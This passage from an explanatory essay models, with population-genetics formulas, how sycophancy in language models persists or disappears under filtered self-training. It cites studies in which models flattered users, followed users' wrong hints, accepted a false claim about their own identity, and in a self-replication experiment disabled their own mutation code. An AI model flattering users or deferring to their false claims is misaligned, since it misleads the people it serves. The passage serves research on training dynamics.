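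| Filter | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| Weak | 5.5% | 10.6% |

With restarts, a tenth of the behaviour comes from the original model, and this tenth acts like Wright's immigrants. It adds half a percentage point of flattery in every round, which the strong filter cannot prevent. It also limits how far the model can move from the original, which helps when the filter is weak. Even with u at 0.02, restarting with the weak filter would hold flattery at about 20% instead of letting it take over.

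When training continues from the last model, the leftover tenth of behaviour comes from a model that has already been through earlier rounds. With the strong filter, that model is nearly clean, so the carryover does little harm. It also makes selection about a tenth weaker, which slightly raises the level at which removal and reappearance balance with either filter. The more serious problem is that nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point if the tendency reappears faster than selection removes it.

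Under these assumptions, continuing training works better when the filter is strong, and restarting works better when it is weak. The nine-tenths figure is invented, and light fine-tuning might change a model much less. In that case, the original model's habits would matter more under restarts, and the filter would take effect more slowly under continued training.

### Eigen's error threshold

The takeover condition resembles a result about the origin of life. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied molecules that copy themselves with many mistakes. As Wilke explains, Eigen found that the mutation rate limits how much information a genome can store. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, selection can no longer keep the population concentrated around the best sequence.

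Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce the idea to two types. The fitter type leaves more offspring, but some of them mutate into the other type. Each type's replacement rate is its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction that are faithful copies, and the fitter type disappears once its rate falls below the other's. In the training loop, plain answers have a relative replacement rate of 1 − u, because training converts some of them into flattering ones, and flattering answers have a rate of 1 − s, because the filter removes some of them. The two rates are equal when u = s, so in this simple case the takeover condition and the error threshold are the same.

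Bull and colleagues also point out that, despite its name, the "error catastrophe" beyond the threshold is the end of a gradual decline. In the loop, the share of plain answers also falls gradually as u rises, so a developer should worry well before u reaches s. With the weak filter, plain answers make up 90% of the eventual output when u is 0.001, 52% when it is 0.005, 5% when it is 0.01, and none when it reaches 0.0105.

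The comparison holds only for two types. Eigen's threshold limits the length of a genome, since a longer sequence has more places for a copying error. The loop's equation has no term for length, and it implies no limit on how much a model can learn. According to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, the best sequence disappears past Eigen's threshold and a finite population wanders among the possible sequences, whereas a loop in which u exceeds s moves steadily towards one recognisable kind of behaviour.

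Reverse changes are also much more plausible in a language model, because a model that flatters can still write a plain answer, whereas a random mutation seldom repairs a damaged gene. Bull and colleagues show that any reverse mutation removes the strict threshold, although a very low rate makes little practical difference. If training turned one flattering answer in 1,000 back into a plain one, the takeover with a u of 0.02 would leave about 9% of answers plain.

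Biologists also disagree about when the threshold exists. Wilke cites a proof that it cannot occur if some mutants are unable to reproduce. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* disputes this, reporting that highly lethal mutations can create a threshold when each further mutation multiplies the harm. That argument concerns genomes with many sites and does not apply to a model with two kinds of answer. In that model, if the filter rejects every flattering answer, s is 1, and flattery cannot take over unless training converts all plain behaviour to flattery.

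All these balances assume a very large sample. Bull and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one if its effective size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above one. With u at 0.001, that product is 800 for 800,000 independent answers, but only about 0.5 for the 521 samples that the last round of *AuXSpec* added. At the strong filter's balance of 0.13%, 521 answers drawn from the model would contain fewer than one flattering answer on average.

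## When sampling noise outweighs the filter

In a finite sample, the share of flattering answers differs slightly from the average the filter would produce. The next model learns the sample's share, and the following round starts from there. When the filter is weak, these chance differences can easily be larger than its effect.

### The Wright–Fisher model in a training loop

The Wright–Fisher model, which bears the names of Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, puts numbers on the chance changes in Crutchfield and Whalen's coin example. Suppose a model flatters in a share x of its answers, N of those answers go into the training set without filtering, and the next model flatters exactly as often as the training set does. For the next model's share, this means that

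- the average is x, so chance has no preferred direction;
- the variance is x(1 − x)/N;
- the probability of no flattering answers at all is (1 − x)^N.

When x is 5% and N is 5,000, the set contains 250 flattering answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, or 0.31 percentage points. A set with no flattering answers is practically impossible at that size, but with only 20 answers it would happen 36% of the time.

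Riis proved that the simplest kind of language model, a table of word frequencies, exactly follows this process when it retrains on its own output. The model writes a text by drawing words at random in proportion to their frequencies, and the next table is a count of the words in that text. A word that appears once in a text of 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, and if it is absent, the model can never write it again. A word that fills k of the M places in a text eventually takes over the whole text with probability k/M and otherwise disappears. Keeping part of the old text in each round slows this down without changing these probabilities.

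Riis also ran the loop with a slightly richer model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 rounds in which the model's output replaced the whole text, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived. When each round replaced only a quarter of the text, more than 82% survived.

Drift can also remove unwanted features. In a small test, Riis scattered variant spellings through Austen's text at a rate of 0.5%, and retraining reduced the number of variants in use although nothing selected against them. Retraining also removed rare words that belonged in the text. By the same arithmetic, if no filter acted on a 5% tendency to flatter and training never brought it back, the tendency would eventually either disappear by chance, with probability 95%, or take over completely, with probability 5%.

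A further theorem connects tables of word frequencies to modern language models, though Riis does not claim that the two behave alike. According to the theorem, a learner that minimises its error in predicting the next word recovers the word probabilities of its training text, if it can represent them. Real training only approximates this, so the calculations below describe an idealised learner.

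### The filter's push and the noise

With a filter, each kept answer is still a random draw, but from the filtered distribution. A weak filter lowers the share by approximately s·x(1 − x) per round on average. The standard deviation of the random change is √(x(1 − x)/N).

When 5% of answers are flattering, the weak filter (s = 0.0105) lowers that share by an average of 0.05 percentage points in one round. With 5,000 kept answers, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.31 points, about six times as large. Flattery would therefore increase in about 42% of first rounds.

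The push accumulates in one direction, whereas random changes partly cancel. After t rounds the total push is about t times as large as in one round, and the noise only √t times. The two are equal when

t = 1/(N·s²·x(1 − x))

With these numbers, that takes about 38 rounds. After six rounds, the model would still have about a one-in-three chance of flattering more than it did at the start.

Both a larger sample and a better filter shorten the wait, but a better filter helps more because the formula squares s. The developer would need 190,000 independent answers for the weak filter's effect to match the noise in a single round, and 800,000 for it to be twice the noise. With only 5,000 answers, the strong filter's first cut, from 5% to 1.1%, is more than ten times the noise.

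Smaller samples add more noise to a run than larger ones. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe repeated retraining as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. In their simplest example, each model estimates an average from data that the previous model produced, and the variance of the final estimate is proportional to the sum of 1/n over all rounds, where n is the number of data points in a round. The sum grows without limit if n stays the same, but stays bounded if n doubles every round. Xu and colleagues proved that, for unbiased learners, n only needs to grow somewhat faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the variance bounded. Few developers would keep increasing the sample size like this over a long run. In a short run, one small round can contribute most of the noise. The 521 samples in the last round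 of *AuXSpec*, for example, would add about seven times as much variance as the 3,610 in its LeetCode round.

### The probability of a takeover

If reappearance is negligible, chance and selection eventually bring the share to either zero or 100%. Kimura (1962) derived a general formula for the probability of each outcome in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*. The version for a training loop can be derived in a few steps.

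Let P(x) be the probability that a tendency with share x eventually takes over. One round changes x a little, but averaged over everything that could happen in that round, the probability of an eventual takeover must stay the same. For small changes this requires

(average change) × P′(x) + ½ × (variance of the change) × P″(x) = 0

where P′ and P″ are the first and second derivatives. Here the average change is −s·x(1 − x) and the variance is x(1 − x)/N. The common factor x(1 − x) cancels, which leaves P″ = 2Ns·P′. With P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1, the solution is

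P(x) = (e^(2Nsx) − 1)/(e^(2Ns) − 1)

As s approaches zero, this becomes P(x) = x, which is Riis's k/M. Kimura's example uses 4Ns instead of 2Ns because it concerns organisms with two copies of each gene. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* writes the number of copies as a separate factor, and setting that factor to one gives the formula above.

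The table applies the formula to the weak filter and a model that starts at 5%. The filter's effect in the first round is 0.05 percentage points in every row.

| Kept answers (N) | N × s | Typical random change in first round | Probability of eventual takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.9 points | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.2 points | 1.5% |
| 521 | 5.5 | 0.95 points | about 1 in 80,000 |
| 5,000 | 53 | 0.31 points | practically zero |
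| 10,000 | 105 | 0.22 points | practically zero |

Without a filter, every entry in the last column would be 5%. With 100 answers, a filter that catches 6% of flattery instead of 5% cuts the risk by more than two-thirds, and with 10,000 answers the risk is around 10^−87.

These eventual outcomes can take a very long time. Crutchfield and Whalen use formulas by Kimura and Tomoko Ohta for how long drift alone takes to produce loss or takeover. For a tendency that starts at 5% in samples of 100, loss takes about 32 rounds on average in the runs where it happens, and takeover takes about 195 in the runs where it happens. With samples of 5,000, the averages are about 1,600 and 9,700 rounds. No published run of filtered self-training comes close to that many rounds. In a run of three to six rounds, the realistic danger from chance is therefore that flattery ends a percentage point or two higher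 than it began. Complete takeover is a concern only for very long chains with very small samples.

Kimura also considered selection whose strength varies randomly between generations, and found that an allele with an advantage on average can still disappear from a very large population. A filter could vary in this way if its judge penalized flattery more in some rounds than in others, perhaps because the prompts changed. If s varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.1, that variation alone would move a 5% share by about 0.5 points per round. This is more than the sampling noise with 5,000 answers, and a larger sample would not reduce it, because a change in the judge's standard affects every answer in that round.

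### The product N × s

The takeover formula depends on N and s only through their product. Drift takes a number of rounds proportional to N to settle the outcome, while selection takes about 1/s rounds to change the odds substantially, so Ns is roughly the ratio of the two times. The filter hardly affects the outcome when Ns is well below 1, because drift settles it first, but determines the outcome when Ns is far above 1.

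Biologists use slightly different thresholds to separate drift from selection. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* puts the neutral range at Ns far below 1 and the range where selection determines the outcome at Ns far above 10, with both drift and selection mattering in between. For the weak filter, Ns reaches 1 at 95 answers and 10 at 950.

By that standard, most self-training loops are large enough for even a very weak filter to remove the tendency in the long run, but they are often too small for its effect to show in a short run. Each round would need about 32,000 independent answers for the weak filter's cumulative effect to match the sampling noise within six rounds. With roughly 1,000 to 32,000 answers per round, the filter would almost certainly remove the tendency eventually if training didn't reintroduce it, but the changes a developer saw over six rounds would be mostly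 chance.

Ohta's nearly neutral theory of evolution concerns the range where Ns is near or below 1. Kimura had argued in 1968 that most molecular evolution comes from neutral mutations spreading by drift. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* explains that Ohta extended this idea to slightly harmful mutations. Selection removes these mutations from large populations but barely affects them in small ones, so the theory predicts that smaller populations accumulate more of them.

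By the same reasoning, two developers who train with the same filter could get different results because one keeps far fewer answers. A single slight tendency would still usually disappear when fewer answers are kept, since it starts rare. But a model has many slight tendencies, and with samples of 100, about 15 in every 1,000 that start at 5% would take over despite the weak filter.

Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to mutation rates. Mutations do harm on average, so selection favors a lower mutation rate. But each further improvement in copying brings a smaller benefit, until the benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* places it at N|s| = 1. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) notes that mutation rates in single-celled organisms with huge populations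 differ from those in vertebrates by two to three orders of magnitude, as the drift-barrier hypothesis predicts. The paper describes it as less clear whether the hypothesis explains differences among mammals.

A filter could meet a drift barrier when flattery varies by degree. Gushing praise is easy to detect, but as training removes it, the remaining flattery becomes fainter and harder for the judge to distinguish from ordinary politeness. If the judge rejected 5.1% of faintly flattering answers and 5% of plain ones, s would be about 0.001. In a loop with 500 answers, Ns would be about 0.5, so chance would largely decide whether the faint flattery stayed. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (2025) adds that the average traits of populations at such a barrier keep wandering within a range that depends on the strength of selection relative to drift, and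 on any bias in mutation.

### Chance around the balance

When training keeps turning plain answers into flattering ones, their share no longer ends at zero. Without noise it would settle at u/s, which is 9.5% for the weak filter when u is 0.001. With noise it fluctuates around that level indefinitely, following a stationary distribution. *Influence of Dominance and Drift on Lethal Mutations in Human Populations* explains this distribution as the fraction of a very long time that a population spends at each frequency.

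Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, brought selection, mutation, migration and drift together in one formula for this distribution. A later commentary on *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* credits the formula with laying the groundwork for Kimura's method. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* gives a version in which the two directions of mutation can have different rates. For a training loop, with v as the rate at which training turns flattering behaviour back into plain behaviour, the density at share x is

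C × e^(−2Nsx) × x^(2Nu − 1) × (1 − x)^(2Nv − 1)

where the constant C makes the total equal to one. The exponential factor is the filter's doing and favours low shares. The power of x shows whether flattery tends to vanish temporarily. If 2Nu is above 1, reappearance keeps the share away from zero, and if it is below 1, the share spends much of its time very close to zero. The last factor does the same at the other end. Some reverse change is necessary for the formula to work, because otherwise a complete takeover would be permanent, but in the next example v can be as low as one in a million without affecting the result.

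With the weak filter, u at 0.001 and 5,000 kept answers, the share of flattering answers hovers near 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It lies between about 4.6% and 16% in 95% of rounds. It changes slowly, typically by 0.4 points from one round to the next and by about 1.3 over ten rounds. A developer could therefore watch flattery rise for ten rounds and look for a cause when nothing about the loop had changed.

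For a weak filter and a low share, the standard deviation is the average share divided by √(2Nu). Nu is the amount of flattering behaviour that training adds each round, measured in answers, and is five in this example. With 800,000 answers, the share would stay within about a quarter of a percentage point of 9.5% most of the time. Lowering s raises the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the share becomes no steadier relative to its average.

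In *Surviving environmental change*, which assumes equal mutation rates in both directions, small populations have a substantial probability of being fixed or nearly fixed for an allele that selection disfavours. If both rates are 0.001, the weak filter would hold the share of flattering answers at 8.6% in a very large loop. With only 100 answers per round, the share would average about 19% over a long time but would seldom be near that figure. It would be below 1% in about 42% of rounds and above 90% in about 9%. Of two developers running identical loops, one could therefore see almost no flattery while the other sees it in nearly every answer.

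### Networks that copy inexactly

All these results assume that the new model reproduces its training data's share exactly. Gilestro tested how far that is true, starting with a simulation in which it holds by construction. The simulation represents knowledge as a set of items, such as facts or skills, each with a probability. Each generation, it draws n samples from the parent, sometimes adds real data, and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in the resulting pool.

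Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two random draws are different items. Without real data, the process is the Wright–Fisher model, and diversity falls by a fraction 1/n per generation, where n is the number of samples. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations. The simulation matched the exact formulas to within 0.5%.

Gilestro then put trained networks through the same kind of loop. Two networks that generate sequences smoothed their data by giving some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. A network that generates images of handwritten digits sharpened its data by concentrating on what was already common, so it lost diversity faster. It began with thirty kinds of digit, counting different stroke thicknesses as separate kinds, and after fifteen generations of training on its own images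 it drew only one. Replacing about 10% of the data with real digits preserved all thirty.

Gilestro reproduced each departure by adding one adjustment to the simulation. Smoothing behaves like mutation towards a fixed set of frequencies, and sharpening behaves like a lower sampling temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Gilestro concludes that a real learner is the Wright–Fisher model plus a bias with a measurable direction and size.

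The direction of smoothing matters a great deal for a slight tendency. If a learner smooths by mixing 2% of an older behaviour, in which 5% of answers flatter, into what it learns from the data, the reappearance rate is 0.001 and the reverse rate is 0.019. In a large sample, the weak filter would then hold flattery at about 3.3%. This is lower than the 9.5% above because smoothing also turns flattery back into plain behaviour. Even so, no filter could bring flattery below 0.1%.

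Suppose instead that a learner sharpens by raising the odds of each behaviour to the power 1.1. A 5% share would fall to 3.8% in one round without any filter, a far larger change than the weak filter makes. If the share were already above 50%, however, sharpening would increase it.

Neither calculation shows what happens to flattery in a large language model. Gilestro measured these biases in small networks and used language models mainly to study the effects of merging several models into one. The direction of the bias could also differ between tendencies in the same model.

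### A round with no flattering answers

In Riis's simplest model, a word that is missing from one text never returns, and Yoon and colleagues also treat the loss of rare words as irreversible. They make an exception for image generators, which can still produce pictures that were absent from the last training set. A language model's tendency to flatter resembles the image case, because its probability almost never falls to zero and it doesn't depend on any single wording. Riis describes a similar recovery in the richer word models, which can often reproduce a lost three-word sequence from shorter sequences that survived.

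Flattery then reappears. With u at 0.001, about five of the next 5,000 answers will flatter, so both the filter and chance can again change how common flattery is.

A clean training set is therefore weak evidence that a loop has purged a tendency, especially when the set is small. With the strong filter at its balance and 521 kept answers per round, the kept set contains no flattering answers in almost nine rounds out of ten, although the model still flatters in about one answer in 790.

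Real data can keep a tendency alive in the same way. In Gilestro's simulation, the number of real samples added in each generation protects diversity from drift, and their share of the training set hardly matters. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity of the source, and ten preserve 95%, however many model-written samples accompany them. Gilestro wants to protect rare knowledge, but the same arithmetic applies to rare faults. If a developer adds 500 human-written answers to every round and 2% of them are flattering, each round gains ten flattering answers, and drift will never remove flattery for good. How common flattery becomes, however, does depend on the share of outside data, as well as on the filter.

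## What counts as the population: outputs, prompts or whole models

One objection to explaining this by drift is that training sets hold thousands of outputs, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and chance should hardly matter at that size. The comparison with genes also looks doubtful, because a population has many separate individuals, whereas a tendency to flatter is stored in the weights of a single model.

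Whether an unwanted tendency is purged or persists depends on what the population consists of, and researchers have defined it in different ways. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, count each prompt-output pair as one member. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), the population is a lineage, meaning the deployed copies of a model or its successive versions. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred populations of whole trained models.

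### A population inside one model

Soubki and colleagues' definition needs only one model. Its population is the range of outputs it might write, each with some probability, and training changes those probabilities. They show that the average level of any trait then follows the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with reweighting + average change in the outputs' own trait scores

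Reweighting is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. The last term is zero for flattery, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever model writes it. For a filter of strength s and a learner that copies its data exactly, the covariance is −s·x(1 − x)/(1 − sx), the same change in the share that the earlier formulas give.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation with reinforcement learning on a small model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how far wrong hints swayed the model's answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Selection can therefore act on a tendency within a single set of weights, even if nobody intended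 to select for it.

The equation describes the average change and leaves out sampling noise, which depends on the number of independent outputs in each round. Each update in this experiment used 128 responses, but they came from only 16 questions.

### Several answers to one prompt

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. A model may nearly always flatter a proud poet who asks for feedback, and almost never flatter someone who asks it to convert miles to kilometres. Eight answers to the poet are therefore weaker evidence of the model's overall rate of flattery than one answer to each of eight different people's prompts.

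Suppose the kept set has m answers per prompt, and any two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The number of flattering answers to one prompt has a variance made up of m terms of x(1 − x), one for each answer, and m(m − 1) terms of ρ·x(1 − x), one for each ordered pair. The total is

m·x(1 − x)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without the correlation, the bracket would equal 1. Survey statisticians call it the design effect, after work by Leslie Kish on samples that include several members of the same household. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would produce the same amount of drift:

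Ne = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the filter keeps 8,000 answers, eight per prompt, and ρ is 0.5, then Ne is 8,000/4.5, or about 1,780. The weak filter's cumulative effect would then take about 107 rounds to match the noise, compared with 24 rounds if all 8,000 answers were independent.

More answers to the same prompts would barely help. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the effective number of answers per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.5, a thousand prompts count as at most 2,000 independent answers, however many the model writes.

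A ρ of 0.5 is high but plausible. It would be 0.47 if one prompt in ten produced flattery half the time and the rest never did. Bay and Yearick found values between 0.41 and 0.61 for whether Llama 3 models solved mathematics problems correctly. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a behaviour, whether models named individual people in their answers, and found a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 outputs were statistically equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

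Different prompts may not be independent either. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each of its rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so the test was worth only about 130 independent questions. Developers who generate training prompts from templates could have the same problem.

Strict filtering shrinks the sample further. If a filter keeps a tenth of the 8,000 answers, the effective size, Ne, depends on how the 800 kept answers are spread across prompts. Ne is 800 if each answers a different prompt, but only 178 if they are all eight answers to each of 100 easy prompts. The limit of ten correct answers per problem in Singh and colleagues' loop therefore also reduces drift.

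When a tendency appears only on rare prompts, the sample relevant to it is much smaller than the total number of outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 responses in all. Only four prompts drew a response that Anthropic's evaluation judged more harmful than a refusal, and one of those four did so in about half its samples. Nearly all the information about this behaviour therefore came from a handful of prompts.

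The table applies the formula to flattery, with ρ set to 0.5 throughout. The last column uses the weak filter. Where the value in that column is well below 1, the outcome depends largely on chance.

| Kept answers | Prompts | N | Ne | Ne × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 84 |
| Eight per prompt | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,780 | 19 |
| Sixty-four per prompt | 125 | 8,000 | 246 | 2.6 |
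| Strict filter, easy prompts only | 100 | 800 | 178 | 1.9 |
| Eight per prompt, counting only poems (1% of prompts) | 10 | 80 | 18 | 0.2 |

So the objection is partly right. With 8,000 answers to 1,000 prompts, even the weak filter would eventually remove general flattery if training didn't bring it back. But a model that flattered only poets could keep the habit or lose it mostly by chance. If one prompt in 1,000 involved a poem, about 37% of rounds with 1,000 prompts would include no poems, and the filter couldn't select against the habit in those rounds.

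*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that the design effect corrects the variance, and that treating Ne as an actual count of answers is only an approximation. The approximation is least reliable for questions such as how often a sample will contain no flattery at all.

The formula also assumes that the developer draws new prompts every round. Bay and Yearick found that almost all the correlation came from differences between problems. After accounting for those differences, repeated answers to one problem were close to independent, with a remaining correlation of about 0.0007. If the developer reuses the same prompts and keeps the same number of answers to each, differences between problems no longer add noise. The sampling variance is then x(1 − x)(1 − ρ)/N, and the 8,000 answers in the example have the same variance as 16,000 independent ones.

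Reusing prompts has a drawback if the model learns its behaviour on each prompt separately. The answers would then form 1,000 populations of eight instead of one population of 8,000. On a prompt that drew flattery half the time, drift would lead the model to flatter always or never after about eleven rounds on average, and the weak filter would have little effect on which. The overall share of flattery might hardly change, because it would rise on some prompts and fall on others. Real models generalise between prompts, so they presumably fall between these extremes.

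### One model per round

Some of the noise comes from training rather than from the sample. Training involves random choices, including the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights, and a number called the seed usually controls them. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds can behave differently.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models while varying the starting weights, the data order or both. Changing either one alone produced nearly as much variation in the models' prediction error as changing both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that varying only the random seed changed results about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest.

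The differences can affect unwanted behaviour too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, although random sampling of the test answers may explain part of the gap. Such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025).

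Suppose the seed shifts the share of flattering answers by half a percentage point in a typical round. At a 5% share, sampling 1,900 independent answers would produce the same amount of noise, but a larger training set does not reduce the noise from the seed. A loop with 800,000 independent answers would therefore drift as if it had fewer than 1,900. The half point is an assumption, and a developer would need repeated runs to measure the actual shift.

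When the developer trains only one model per round, its successor inherits the whole shift. If an unlucky seed raises flattery from 5% to 5.5%, the new model writes the next round's answers at 5.5%, and there is no sister model at 5% to replace it. The filter still removes flattering answers at its usual rate, but it compares answers, not models. Deploying many copies doesn't help either. In *Alignment by Socialization*, all copies in a lineage follow the same policy, so choosing between them would not change what the next version inherits.

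Small chance differences early in reinforcement learning can also grow. The research group Geodesic simulated a learner with two equally rewarded actions and a third that earned less. Runs that began with the two better actions equally likely came to favour different ones, because whichever action the learner happened to sample more at first received larger updates and became more common. Larger batches and smaller learning steps reduced the differences between runs. Plain filtering and retraining lacks this feedback, since two kinds of answer that pass equally often keep the same relative frequency on average.

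*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) illustrates how much results can vary with real models. It tested seven ways of training a model to agree with itself, most of which used the model's own outputs as training data. All seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, but sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The runs covered several models as well as several seeds, so differences between models could explain some of this variation, as could chance. Either way, a developer who did only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

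### Choosing among candidate models

Selection can act on whole models if the developer trains several in each round and keeps the best. How well this works depends on how much the candidates differ and how accurately the developer can measure the difference. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the breeder's equation, a standard formula for how much of a selected advantage is real. In the simplest case, the expected improvement over the average candidate is

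κ × V/√(V + E)

where V is the variance of the candidates' true rates, E is the variance of the measurement error, and κ is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve. For four candidates κ is 1.03, and for sixteen it is 1.77.

Suppose the candidates' true flattery rates average 5%, with the same half-point standard deviation as before. The table gives the expected reduction in flattery from keeping the candidate that does best on the test.

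| Candidates | Independent test answers per candidate | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 0.16 points |
| 16 | 200 | 0.27 points |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.47 points |

Improving the test has a larger effect here than quadrupling the number of training runs. The smallest reduction is about three times the weak filter's first-round reduction, but tiny compared with the strong filter's 3.9 points.

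Hu and Tang studied models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test. With 16 test items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals was real. By the end of a run, scores on the 16 items exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when the test had 256 items. The candidates here were instructions, but selecting among sets of weights on a noisy test should run into the same problem.

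Their mathematics also includes a counterpart to the nearly neutral theory. If every proposed change does the same small amount of harm, and each round uses new test items, a loop that keeps whatever scores better will get steadily worse while recording an improvement at every step.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the problem in real checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in training. The developers had compared checkpoints on 36 questions. When they retested on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The small test was still of some use, because the version they had ranked first stayed first.

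A larger test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, chooses the checkpoint that scores best on new questions, judged by the same standard used for the training reward. New questions guard against memorised answers. But if the same judge filtered a loop's outputs and chose its models, and that judge failed to detect flattery, neither step would select against it.

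Selection also works only if the candidates differ. The developers of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, set release requirements for checkpoints in advance, and no checkpoint met them all. Every checkpoint in the later part of the run failed the same requirement by accepting a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The developers waived that requirement, and the released model still has the fault.

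### Muller's ratchet and saved checkpoints

A population that reproduces without sex can permanently lose its healthiest members. Offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. If every individual with the fewest mutations happens to die without offspring, the next-best group becomes the healthiest, and only a rare reverse mutation can restore the lost group. The same can then happen to the next-best group. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964, and biologists call it Muller's ratchet because a ratchet turns in only one direction.

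The ratchet turns faster when the group with the fewest harmful mutations is small. In John Haigh's 1978 model, a population of N has about N × e^(−U/s) individuals without harmful mutations, where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation and s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. If N is 1,000, U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, only about seven individuals have no harmful mutations, and a few unlucky generations could eliminate them.

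A loop that trains one model per round is even more vulnerable, because it has no second model to fall back on. A slight fault that the filter doesn't detect can pass to the next model, which may then acquire another. The ratchet is a poor comparison for tendencies that the filter does detect, because filtering can lower their share again.

Developers can also save every model, a remedy that an asexual population lacks. If flattery rises in round five, they can return to the model from round four and train again with a different seed or better data. They can also merge the weights of several models, much as sexual reproduction combines genes from two parents. Going back loses any useful progress from the later rounds, and it only works if the developer notices the fault and has a checkpoint without it.

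### An experiment with self-replicating models

In Hintze's experiment, selection acted on whole models over many generations. Each organism was a language model that, when prompted, wrote out a text called its genome. The genome was a program that built a new model and trained it to write the same genome. Mistakes in the writing were the mutations. The models had roughly 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, far fewer than a practical language model.

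In one experiment, a population of 100 models competed for 16 generations under a fixed computing budget. Models that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. The ancestor was deliberately designed to copy itself poorly, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. In generations one to three, between 7 and 12 of the 100 models worked. Two helpful mutations then spread through the population, and by the end 92% of offspring were exact copies.

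Hintze also followed three single lineages, two for about 300 steps and one for 107. Each step replaced the parent with its fittest tested offspring, even if that offspring was worse than the parent. This resembles a training loop that makes a few candidates each round and never returns to an old checkpoint.

What adapted depended on what Hintze selected:

- The first lineage carried a short story in its genome, and selection favoured accurate, cheap copying. The computation needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The story lost words and its title, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original.
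- The second carried 100 facts under the same kind of selection. It found no helpful mutations. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed in the text, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.
- The third carried instructions for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection favoured only the game score. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps.

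The facts are a cleaner example of drift than the story, because two large deletions made the story easier to copy and selection may have favoured those deletions. Each lineage ran only once, so the results show that unselected content can decay but give little idea of how fast it usually does.

In a further experiment, the models copied their weights directly, with random changes. The experiment ran 400 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations, and their average game score rose from 50% to at most 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them, which biologists call mutational meltdown. Another twelve populations survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations, and then stopped evolving.

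In the game-playing lineage, even the copying machinery decayed where selection didn't act on it. An early mutation doubled the computation needed for a copy, and a later one damaged the code that varied the game instructions, which could then no longer produce three of the twelve possible letters. A developer's filter usually sits outside the model and can't decay this way, but a model that judges its own outputs has the filter in its weights. Its ability to recognise flattery could weaken if nothing in the loop tests it.

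## When some forms of the tendency escape the filter

The calculations so far assumed that every flattering answer had the same chance of rejection. Real flattery ranges from calling an ordinary question brilliant to leaving a deserved criticism out of a review, and a judge may catch nearly all the gushing praise without ever noticing the missing criticism. Such a filter can look very successful in the first round but remove almost no flattery in later rounds.

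### Obvious and subtle flattery

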